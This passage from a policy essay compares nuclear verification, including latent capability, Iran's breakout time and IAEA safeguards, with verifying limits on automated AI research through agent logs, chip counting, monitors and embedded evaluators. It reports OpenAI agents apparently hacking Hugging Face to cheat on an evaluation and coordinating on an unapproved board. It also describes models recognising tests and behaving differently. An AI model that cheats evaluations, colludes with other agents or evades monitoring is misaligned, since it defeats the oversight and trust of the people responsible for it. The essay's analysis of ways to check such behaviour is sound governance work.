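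Governments can draw a line even when change is gradual. Enrichment is gradual, and nothing about the critical mass makes 20 per cent a better limit than 18 or 22. Governments could choose a number because they knew that about 90 per cent was weapons-grade and could calculate how much work remained from any point below it. Nobody knows what level of AI research automation corresponds to 90 per cent enrichment, or whether a company at 26 per cent on Anthropic's index has done a tenth of the work of getting there or most of it.

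## How quickly could someone below the line cross it?

A country can obey every limit on enrichment and still be within months of a bomb, because it keeps its centrifuges and engineers. Latent capability is the ability to make a forbidden thing quickly without having made it. A government that keeps this ability on purpose, as insurance, is hedging. Any limit set below the dangerous level leaves some latent capability, so the limit's value depends on how long the remaining steps take and whether anyone could interrupt them.

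### Japan and the hedge

Japan is the usual example of a country below the line that could cross it quickly. It enriches uranium, has built a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho and owns roughly 45 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, but Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes at home, which is over a thousand significant quantities. IAEA inspectors monitor the Japanese plants, and no credible analyst believes the country has a weapon. The book chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a 1999 assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could build a crude device within a year. Other analysts' estimates range from under six months to two years.

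Levite introduced the idea of hedging in *Never Say Never Again*, which tries to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He found that many governments had abandoned their weapons programmes, held back from starting one, or hedged. He gave most of the credit to the United States, for creating a political climate that steered them away from the bomb.

Scholars disagree about whether Japan is hedging. Hughes (2008) accepts that Japan still has the option of building a bomb, and that political leaders have made sure the constitution and other laws would not be much of an obstacle. But he sees nobody leading the country toward a bomb, and he rejects the term "hedging". Samuels and Schoff, who analyse Japan's policy as a hedge, connect the debate to changes in the region such as China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the end of the Cold War.

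The disagreement is about motive, which inspectors cannot measure. A government might build an enrichment plant to keep a weapons option or to secure its fuel supply. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, points out that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, so countries now have a commercial reason to want plants of their own. But Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, counted 32 countries that had at some time been able to enrich or reprocess, and only five of them had never had a weapons programme. In their statistical analysis, rivalries, alliances and economic capacity helped explain which countries acquired the technology, while energy needs generally did not.

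### Does it pay to stop just short?

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways a country without a bomb might use its potential to build one. It can threaten to arm itself if a rival does something it dislikes, as the Shah of Iran did in 1974. It can rely on an attacker's fear that it would build and use a bomb in a long war, as Japan does in the chapter's interpretation. Or it can leave rivals unsure whether it already has a bomb. Before the 1991 ground war, the American commander in the Gulf worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device ready to use against his troops, although Iraq never finished one.

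Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, tested whether latent capability protects a country. They listed every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find from 1939 to 2012, which came to 241 plants in 31 countries. Ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. They counted a country as having latent capability if it had even one working plant, including a laboratory-scale one. They then recorded, for pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other. Latent capability reduced a country's chance of being the target by nearly 40 per cent, with other factors held constant. The effect remained when they accounted separately for active bomb programmes, but they described their findings as far from definitive.

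*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The paper looked at violent disputes and found no evidence that rivals attacked latent countries less often. It also found that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on latent countries, and that these countries started more disputes.

Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from what each team counted, since militarised disputes include threats that end without violence. A deeper problem is that countries do not acquire the plants at random. If governments with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build them, latency will appear to cause disputes that would have happened anyway, but if rich countries with strong allies are more likely to build them, latency will appear to prevent disputes. Statistical controls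 remove only part of this bias.

Latent capability may be more useful for bargaining than for deterrence. According to New Books Network's summary of Tristan A. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), a country with too little technology cannot make a believable threat to build a bomb, while one with too much cannot make a believable promise not to. Volpe puts the best bargaining position at about the point where a country becomes able to produce bomb material. The bookseller Abbey's lists his cases as Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. Whitlark and Mehta agree that West Germany used its latent capability to get better terms from the United States in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

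Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but they show that a government may want to go up to the line and stay there. Its neighbours cannot be sure it will stay, so they care how quickly it could cross if it changed its mind.

### How the Iran deal bought a year

The usual measure is breakout time, which is how long a country would need to go from the permitted state to having enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), it depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its existing uranium stockpile.

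In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time at the start of the talks at a matter of weeks, while the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) gives two to three months. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen the breakout time to a year and keep it there for at least a decade.

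The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, measured as the gas that centrifuges use. It let Iran enrich with up to 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s, the first and least capable generation. The limit on centrifuges ran for 10 years and the other two for 15. Iran also accepted restrictions on testing better centrifuges.

The arithmetic starts with separative work, the measure of enrichment effort. From Iran's production records, Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated that each IR-1 did about 0.79 units a year:

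yearly output = 5,060 × 0.79 ≈ 4,000 units

The project assumed a bomb with 16 kg of uranium in its core. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 4,000 units, including processing losses, or 12 months. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, used the IAEA's larger significant quantity and estimated about 5,000 units. The formula in the previous section gives about 5,400 units, or 16 months.

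Iran could save some of that time by using its permitted stock. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough to make 6.7 kg at 90 per cent for about 350 units of work. A significant quantity is about 27.8 kg at that level, so Iran would have to make the other 21 kg from natural uranium, which takes about 4,060 units:

time = (350 + 4,060) / 4,000 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

The Wisconsin Project's figures show how much each limit contributes. They use the smaller bomb and a stock at 3.5 per cent:

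| Starting material | 9,000 centrifuges (running in October 2015) | 5,060 centrifuges (the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| A full bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium | 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Natural uranium only | 6.8 months | 12 months |

Cutting the number of centrifuges by almost half makes breakout take less than twice as long, while removing the stock of enriched uranium makes it take about four times as long. Defense One notes that negotiators could trade one limit for another, such as by allowing more enriched uranium but fewer centrifuges.

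The cap on enrichment level matters because the more enriched uranium already is, the less work it takes to reach weapons grade. A country with uranium at 60 per cent needs only about 42 kg for one significant quantity, and enriching it the rest of the way takes about 114 units of enrichment work. The 5,060 centrifuges that would need 13 months under the deal's limits could in theory do this in about ten days. By late 2024, after the deal had broken down and Iran had installed better machines, it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for five or six bombs in less than two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

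Even the one-year figure depended on a disputed assumption. Iran had about 1,000 of the more capable IR-2m centrifuges, which the deal required it to dismantle and store under IAEA monitoring, as NTI's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal* describes. American officials assumed that Iran would not reinstall them during a breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* assumed that it would, and estimated a breakout time of eight months. The institute's assumption is more plausible, because Iran did redeploy such machines fairly quickly after 2018.

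Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that breakout time ends once there is enough uranium gas for one bomb. Turning the gas into metal, building the weapon and fitting it to a missile would take several months or longer, and few governments would risk so much for a single untested bomb. American intelligence agencies thought that Iran was more likely to use secret plants, known as "sneak-out". Starting from nothing at secret sites would take much longer, as Defense One says, but the outside world might not know that work had begun.

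### The condition a control has to meet

The negotiators wanted a year because other governments would need time to find out what Iran was doing and to act. Any control on a step that comes before the danger has to satisfy the same condition:

crossing time > detection time + response time

Crossing time is how long it takes to get from the first forbidden act to the result the rule exists to prevent. For the Iran deal, that result was a bomb's worth of material, so crossing time was the same as breakout time. Under the deal, if inspectors had taken a full month to notice, the IAEA's deadline for material of this kind, governments would still have had most of a year to negotiate, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack. With a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, Iran could have had the material before the month was over.

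### A laboratory that obeys the ban

Suppose a law forbids AI systems from doing research that improves AI unless people approve each stage, and a company obeys it. The company still has the weights of its best model, the software that its agents use to run experiments, the chips and the staff. It needs most of these for its ordinary business. An engineer might be able to cross the line in an afternoon just by changing a setting so that the agents start the next training run without waiting for approval.

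Breakout time for the forbidden activity itself is therefore close to zero, and no inspector could give warning of it. What a control can still do is interrupt the research before it produces a system that people cannot control. Nobody knows how long that would take, but it is possible to work out how far the company would get before anyone stopped it:

progress = pace × (detection time + response time)

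Here "normal pace" means AI progress without much automated research. A detection delay of three months is plausible because METR's study of Anthropic took about that long from start to published report, even with Anthropic cooperating. The table adds three months for a government to respond.

| | At twice the normal pace | At ten times the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| After three months undetected | 6 months of progress | 30 months of progress |
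| After three more months to respond | 12 months of progress | 60 months of progress |

In the three months before detection, a violator moving at twice the normal pace would gain a three-month lead over a competitor that followed the rules. That is a commercial advantage but perhaps not an irreversible one. At ten times the normal pace, the lead would be more than two years.

The same calculation indicates how far before the danger point a government would have to draw its line. If the violator moved at twice the normal pace, the line would have to be at least a year of normal progress before that point. At ten times the pace, it would have to be five years before. In that case, if the danger were only two years away today, the government should have stopped everyone three years ago.

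Hedging would make this harder. A company that expected the ban to lapse, or suspected a rival of cheating, would want to keep its research agents ready by using them on permitted work. An inspector would find the same tools there as at a company that only used agents to write software. Volpe's trade-off suggests a further difficulty for governments. A country can reassure others by stopping before it is able to produce bomb material, but the leading AI developers already have what they would need to cross the line, so they could offer little except promises and inspections.

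### How fast would it really go?

A tenfold pace is a worst case, and a company probably would not reach it within three months. Early gains may be slow because unsupervised agents would make mistakes and the company would have to build new ways to check their work. Suppose the pace rose steadily from normal to ten times normal over a year. The company would then make a little over six months of progress in the first three months, about the same as at a constant double pace. After six months it would have made about 19 months of progress, instead of the 60 it would make at a constant tenfold pace. Quick detection is much more useful under this assumption, because most of the progress comes late. But the steady rise is only a guess, and a company could get through the slow period before breaking the rule by testing its agents on permitted research.

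Compute may also hold progress back. If we extend Cotra's model from the previous section to a tenfold pace, better methods would have to improve 19 times as fast if they account for half of normal progress, and 14.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. With a fixed supply of chips, labour would then have to be roughly 210 to 360 times as productive, compared with the factor of 12 that Anthropic's employees claimed. If labour counted for 70 per cent of research output instead of half, it would have to be about 45 to 70 times as productive. Either way, a tenfold pace is a long way off, whereas METR thought Anthropic was already at about double pace on well-specified tasks.

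A ban could also limit the means of crossing the line, as the Iran deal did. Iran had to give up most of its centrifuges and enriched uranium and stop enriching above 3.67 per cent. An AI agreement could cap the chips a company may use for experiments, or forbid it to keep software that lets agents run the whole research process without people. Counting chips is a separate problem. Slower research would make crossing take longer, even if inspections did not improve.

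The cap would have to cover the chips that serve customers. These may be a company's largest stock of computing power, and it could move many of them to research by turning customers away. Leaving them out would repeat the American assumption about the stored centrifuges, and the chips would not even need reinstalling. Weights are even harder to cap. Like enriched uranium, they store work already done, in this case training. Inspectors could confirm that Iran had shipped its surplus uranium to Russia, but a company that deleted its weights could have kept a copy.

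Finally, the Iran deal restricted research on better centrifuges, and the Wisconsin Project expected breakout time to shrink once those restrictions eased after ten years. A ban aimed only at automated AI research would still let people find better methods, and each improvement would let the same chips do more. If a cap kept violators a year from crossing the line when governments agreed to it, that time would shrink every year unless they kept lowering the cap.

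## What evidence does automated AI research leave?

If a company could make months of forbidden progress in weeks, inspectors would need to find evidence quickly. Nuclear inspectors can learn what a plant made years earlier from dust wiped off its walls. AI research produces code, ideas and model weights, which a company can copy to another site or delete. Several critics think this alone rules out the nuclear model.

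### The no-trace objection

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, they argue, leave distinctive traces that inspectors can measure in tiny amounts, and a country that cannot get these materials cannot build a nuclear weapon. AI, they write, is "essentially software-based and general-purpose", and companies increasingly design it for mass use. Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and strict audits.

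In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart (2023) argues that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. He also argues that nobody had yet shown a credible way for AI to destroy the world. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, which appears to summarise the same article, adds that AI is intangible and that private companies dominate it.

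A newer version of the objection is that inspectors may be unable to measure what an AI model can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six systems of oversight and gives the IAEA his top mark for accountability, because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. They can do this without knowing how to design a bomb. But an AI evaluator has to invent a test that brings out a model's abilities, and a model more capable than the evaluator may recognise the test and behave differently. Rost cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. Tests can also show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgements, but the argument about inspectors does not depend on them.

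Afina and Lewis's argument is most persuasive for models whose weights are already public, because inspectors can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It is less persuasive for the leading developers, whose training they acknowledge can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Physical traces also help only if inspectors look in the right place, which they failed to do in Iraq.

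Rost's argument applies mainly to rules about what a model can do. A limit on automated research concerns who did the work, which is often easier to check. An inspector does not have to be as clever as an agent to read that it started a training run without human approval. But the inspector would need much more expertise to judge a company's reply that the run was safety research, or that a manager had understood the plan before approving it.

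The critics' strongest point is that AI research leaves little permanent evidence. Nearly all the evidence consists of records that the inspected company made itself, with nothing like the plutonium decay that exposed North Korea's false declaration. It is still an open question how good those records are. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses the IAEA's tools one at a time instead of accepting or rejecting the whole model, and each kind of evidence from AI research needs the same separate assessment.

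### How visible are 30,000 agents?

Electricity use shows how hard a data centre is working but not what it is working on. Someone who could watch the traffic between its chips could usually tell whether they were doing a large training run or running a finished model for customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data because they are adjusting the same weights. When the model is serving customers, small groups of chips answer separate requests.

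That does not help much with automated research, because a research agent is a finished model answering requests. A customer's agent repairing accounting software and a company's own agent rewriting a training program can use the same model and produce the same kind of traffic. The experiments the research agent launches do look like training, but they look the same when a person designs them.

Anthropic has published enough to allow a rough estimate of the scale. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The share of a company's chips that they occupy depends on how many agents can use one chip at once and how many chips the company has:

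share = (number of agents / agents per chip) / company's chips

Several agents can share a chip because each spends part of its time waiting for code to run and because a chip can process many requests at once. The values below are assumptions chosen to give a wide range, and none comes from Anthropic.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Chips needed for 30,000 agents | 1,500 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
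| Company's chips | 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Share of the company's chips | 0.08 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 6 per cent |

In the middle case, the agents would draw about 8 megawatts, or 0.6 per cent of the company's 1,400, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. If inspectors could measure the company's total chip use with the same 1 per cent uncertainty as plutonium at Rokkasho, and accepted the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms, they would detect an undeclared use of that size only about 15 per cent of the time.

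The experiments might use more chips than the agents do. If one agent in ten kept a server of eight chips busy, the experiments would take 24,000 chips, or 2.4 per cent of the total in the middle case. Human researchers also run experiments, so heavy chip use would not show whether people or agents had designed them. The count of 30,000 agents includes those doing ordinary engineering and leaves out Anthropic's other platforms.

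To distinguish automated research from customers' work, an outsider would need to know which accounts sent the requests and, ideally, what the requests contained. The company has both, but sharing the contents with an inspector would be sensitive because the same machines may also process customers' private data. Evidence from outside the building can therefore show that a company could be automating research on a large scale, but cannot confirm that it is doing so.

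### What a finished model reveals

Outsiders can also test the models a company releases. A better model shows that research succeeded but reveals little about whether people or AI did it. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

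The most relevant models may never reach the public. According to The Indian Express, METR's study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October and accounted for much of the acceleration it found. METR also learned of an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. An inspector who tested only public products would have missed the systems doing the research.

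If a company's models improved much faster than its known chips would explain, inspectors would still have a reason to ask for its records, much as the mismatched plutonium isotopes gave the IAEA a reason to ask North Korea for access. But the expected rate of improvement is far less certain than the physics of plutonium, so an innocent discovery could also look suspicious.

### Logs and experiment records

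Agent logs are the best evidence that AI did the research. A full log contains the instructions the agent received, the steps it took, the tools it used and the results. From it, an inspector can see whether a person or the agent proposed an experiment, and whether anyone intervened. Experiment records add the code and data used in each training run, when it started and which account launched it. With both, an inspector could trace the work that produced a model.

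Anthropic already does something similar to calculate the share of research that Claude leads. Mint reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal documents. It also sorted its chip use by purpose. In one week of July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. A company that can publish these figures could also give them to an inspector, who would have to check how it had labelled the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic pointed to the lack of standard methods for such measurements.

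The amount of material is a serious problem. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked more than 21,000 over the month, or about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to people for review. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review roughly one transcript in every one to two million. Any inspector would also have to rely on software to choose what to read.

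A company could delete or alter its logs. Nuclear rules deal with part of this problem by requiring states to keep records, which the IAEA's 1972 model agreement says must be held for at least five years in the case of accounting records. An AI rule could do the same and treat a missing log as a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what it had contained. A company could also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code calculated from their full contents. Any later change to the logs would produce a different code. Like a seal on a drum of uranium, the fingerprint would help inspectors detect tampering, but it would not show that the logs were accurate to begin with.

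### What the logs showed after the July incident

An incident in July 2026 tested this kind of evidence. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

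METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, then investigated. In its report of 26 August, METR described about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 had joined the attack. METR also found evidence of motive, as the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scoring worked. The records documented the attack in detail, but OpenAI did not recognise it while it was happening.

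The investigators had little time to read those records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three people worked on the case and at first had two days on site, which later visits extended to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Rost's concern about the ability of inspectors therefore already applies in practice, because the investigators could not read the records of a thousand agents without using AI whose conclusions they did not fully trust.

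The incident also had a victim outside the company, who noticed. If a company let its agents do forbidden research on its own chips, nobody outside would have been harmed yet, so nobody would ask for the logs. An inspectorate would need the right to examine the logs without waiting for a complaint.

Even investigators with good access cannot always determine how much the agents contributed. METR wrote of its study of Anthropic that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. An inspector might prove that agents had run thousands of experiments but be unable to show whether people were directing the research.

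### Staff and whistleblowers

Employees can help answer that question because they know whether managers understood the plans they approved. Their testimony is evidence about automation itself, not just computer use. It can also direct inspectors to records they would not otherwise have requested, as a defector's information did in Iraq. But people exaggerate, misremember and protect their employers.

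Automation also reduces the number of people who could report a violation. Iraq's calutron programme employed thousands of people, any of whom might have talked. A company whose agents do most of the research may need only a small team to supervise them, and it chooses who is on that team. The team would shrink as the agents improve.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*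 reports that all three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, particularly where no law defines what they may disclose.

Courts can demand more evidence than evaluators can. A judge can order a company to produce its internal records, and lawyers can question its staff under oath. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits usually produce evidence long after the event, so they are better suited to punishing a violation than to interrupting one.

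### Combining six weak signals

None of this evidence is reliable alone. The most developed reply to the no-trace objection is that governments could combine it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task much as the IAEA does. Inspectors must check that the computing a party has declared follows the rules, and that no large amount of computing is undeclared. The paper proposes six layers of verification:

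- Security features built into AI chips could keep records of what the chips do.
- Network taps, devices that both sides have vetted, could intercept the data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure quantities such as power use, and a separate trusted computer could check whether the declared work accounts for the total.
- Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward employees who report violations confidentially.
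- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies could collect information on their own.

The advantage of combining them is easy to calculate. If each layer had only a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers were fully independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be:

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

But the layers would not be fully independent. A project that used few chips might escape all three hardware layers for the same reason, leaving a chance of about 49 per cent that at least one of the other three would detect it. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for several months, so the 6,000 chips in the middle estimate above would only just be within its scope. The 20 per cent figure is also made up for illustration, since nobody has measured how well any layer would work against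 a determined cheat.

The framework would need some adaptation for a rule on automated research. It is mainly meant to establish which models, data and code a party used so that inspectors can test them, but inspectors of automated research also need to know who wrote the code. They could find this out by combining hardware records with agent logs. The hardware records would list the training runs, and the logs would show who or what started each one. Inspectors would then investigate any run without a matching log, as they investigate missing plutonium.

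Baker and colleagues think governments could set up the layers that depend on people fairly quickly. They expect that parties could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, and that some existing chips may need replacing. They also suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation and presume that the party has something to hide, as nuclear practice often does.

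### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the way bank regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Such evaluators could read logs, watch experiments and talk to staff as the work happens, which would address most of the difficulties above. Anthropic has since made more progress on its promise than OpenAI has.

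Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay it directly. The choice is awkward because Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October Anthropic also let in six METR researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR's *Featured Research* page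 says that it takes no payment for such work, although companies have given it free access to their models.

These terms followed a dispute. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve what evaluators publish if it has not worked with them before.

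In a small initial trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that stayed in the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

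On 16 November the company announced larger arrangements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may talk to |
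| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research negotiated useful protections with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. But if employees tell Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it.

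Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This is a large omission for a check on automated research, because Anthropic relied partly on Slack to estimate its own automation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

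By OpenAI's description, none of the four evaluators is assigned to measure how much of the company's research is done by AI. Apollo will look at how models behave when employees use them inside the company. It may see some of the relevant logs, but it will be looking for sabotage. METR's assignment at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and company practices in general, so METR is freer to ask about automation.

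Resident nuclear inspectors also work under restrictions. A government can refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023, and the IAEA must protect commercial secrets. But the agency employs its own inspectors, and a safeguards agreement gives them access that a plant's operator cannot redefine at the end of a pilot. They report to an international body, not directly to the public. AI companies could accept similar reporting more easily than open publication, because an inspector could give a government the sensitive evidence in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic's evaluators have some of this independence under a contract, but neither company has to renew the access.

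## Could chips be counted the way uranium is?

The main reply to the no-trace objection is that a company that deletes its logs still needs chips to do AI research. Advanced AI needs scarce, expensive chips in large buildings that draw a great deal of power, so inspectors could count the hardware instead of looking for the software. Belfield (2024) makes this argument in response to Afina and Lewis in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He concedes that a trained model is intangible, but argues that training it takes costly equipment and a lot of electricity.

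*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons to control AI through compute. Outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, inspectors can count them and measure their speed, and very few companies make them. Power draw is one way to detect a cluster, since 20,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute) use more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The other ingredients of AI are harder to control, since nobody can take back an algorithm, for example, after it is published.

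The same paper compares chip-making with uranium mining and AI training with enrichment, but describes the comparison as inexact because a chip does the processing rather than being processed. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The IAEA's ordinary accounts cover uranium and plutonium, not centrifuges. The nearest nuclear precedent for counting chips is the 2015 Iran deal, under which inspectors monitored the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges.

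### What Baker and Belfield propose

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether an AI treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear treaties have been. He listed the reasons governments had given for resisting nuclear inspections, then considered how each would apply to rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips with built-in verification features.

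Secrecy was one obstacle to inspections. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all of them already tell the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Inspectors under the 2010 New START treaty counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Cost was another obstacle, but Baker's rough calculations put the cost of chip inspections at or below what governments accept for nuclear ones, as long as the rules cover only data centres. Governments also lacked precedents at first, so the IAEA began with research reactors and expanded. Baker suggests that AI inspectors also start small and expand.

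Baker's optimism depends on engineers finding a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what they compute, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can extend later. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, and later led the RAND study that proposed six layers of verification.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, similar to the NPT's rule on exports, under which members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. He argues that buyers would have to stay compliant because chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile would be a poor substitute for continued supply. Because the main suppliers are in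 the United States and allied countries, he thinks the scheme could start without China.

Belfield also helped write the Sastry paper, so the two don't support the idea independently. His main assumption, which he acknowledges, is that the best AI will keep needing more compute. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters.

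### Chips and uranium compared

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled equipment | One company for some steps | Chips |
| Detectability | Radiation and identifiable dust | Power use and heat, but only from large clusters | Uranium and plutonium |
| Effect of use | A reactor uses up fuel, and a bomb destroys its core | The same chip can do one training run after another | Uranium and plutonium |
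| Civilian demand | Mostly power stations, which need uranium below 5 per cent | Businesses of every kind, using the same chips as AI researchers | Uranium and plutonium |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, unchanged for decades | Falls as algorithms improve | Uranium and plutonium |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Almost free once a model is trained | Uranium and plutonium |

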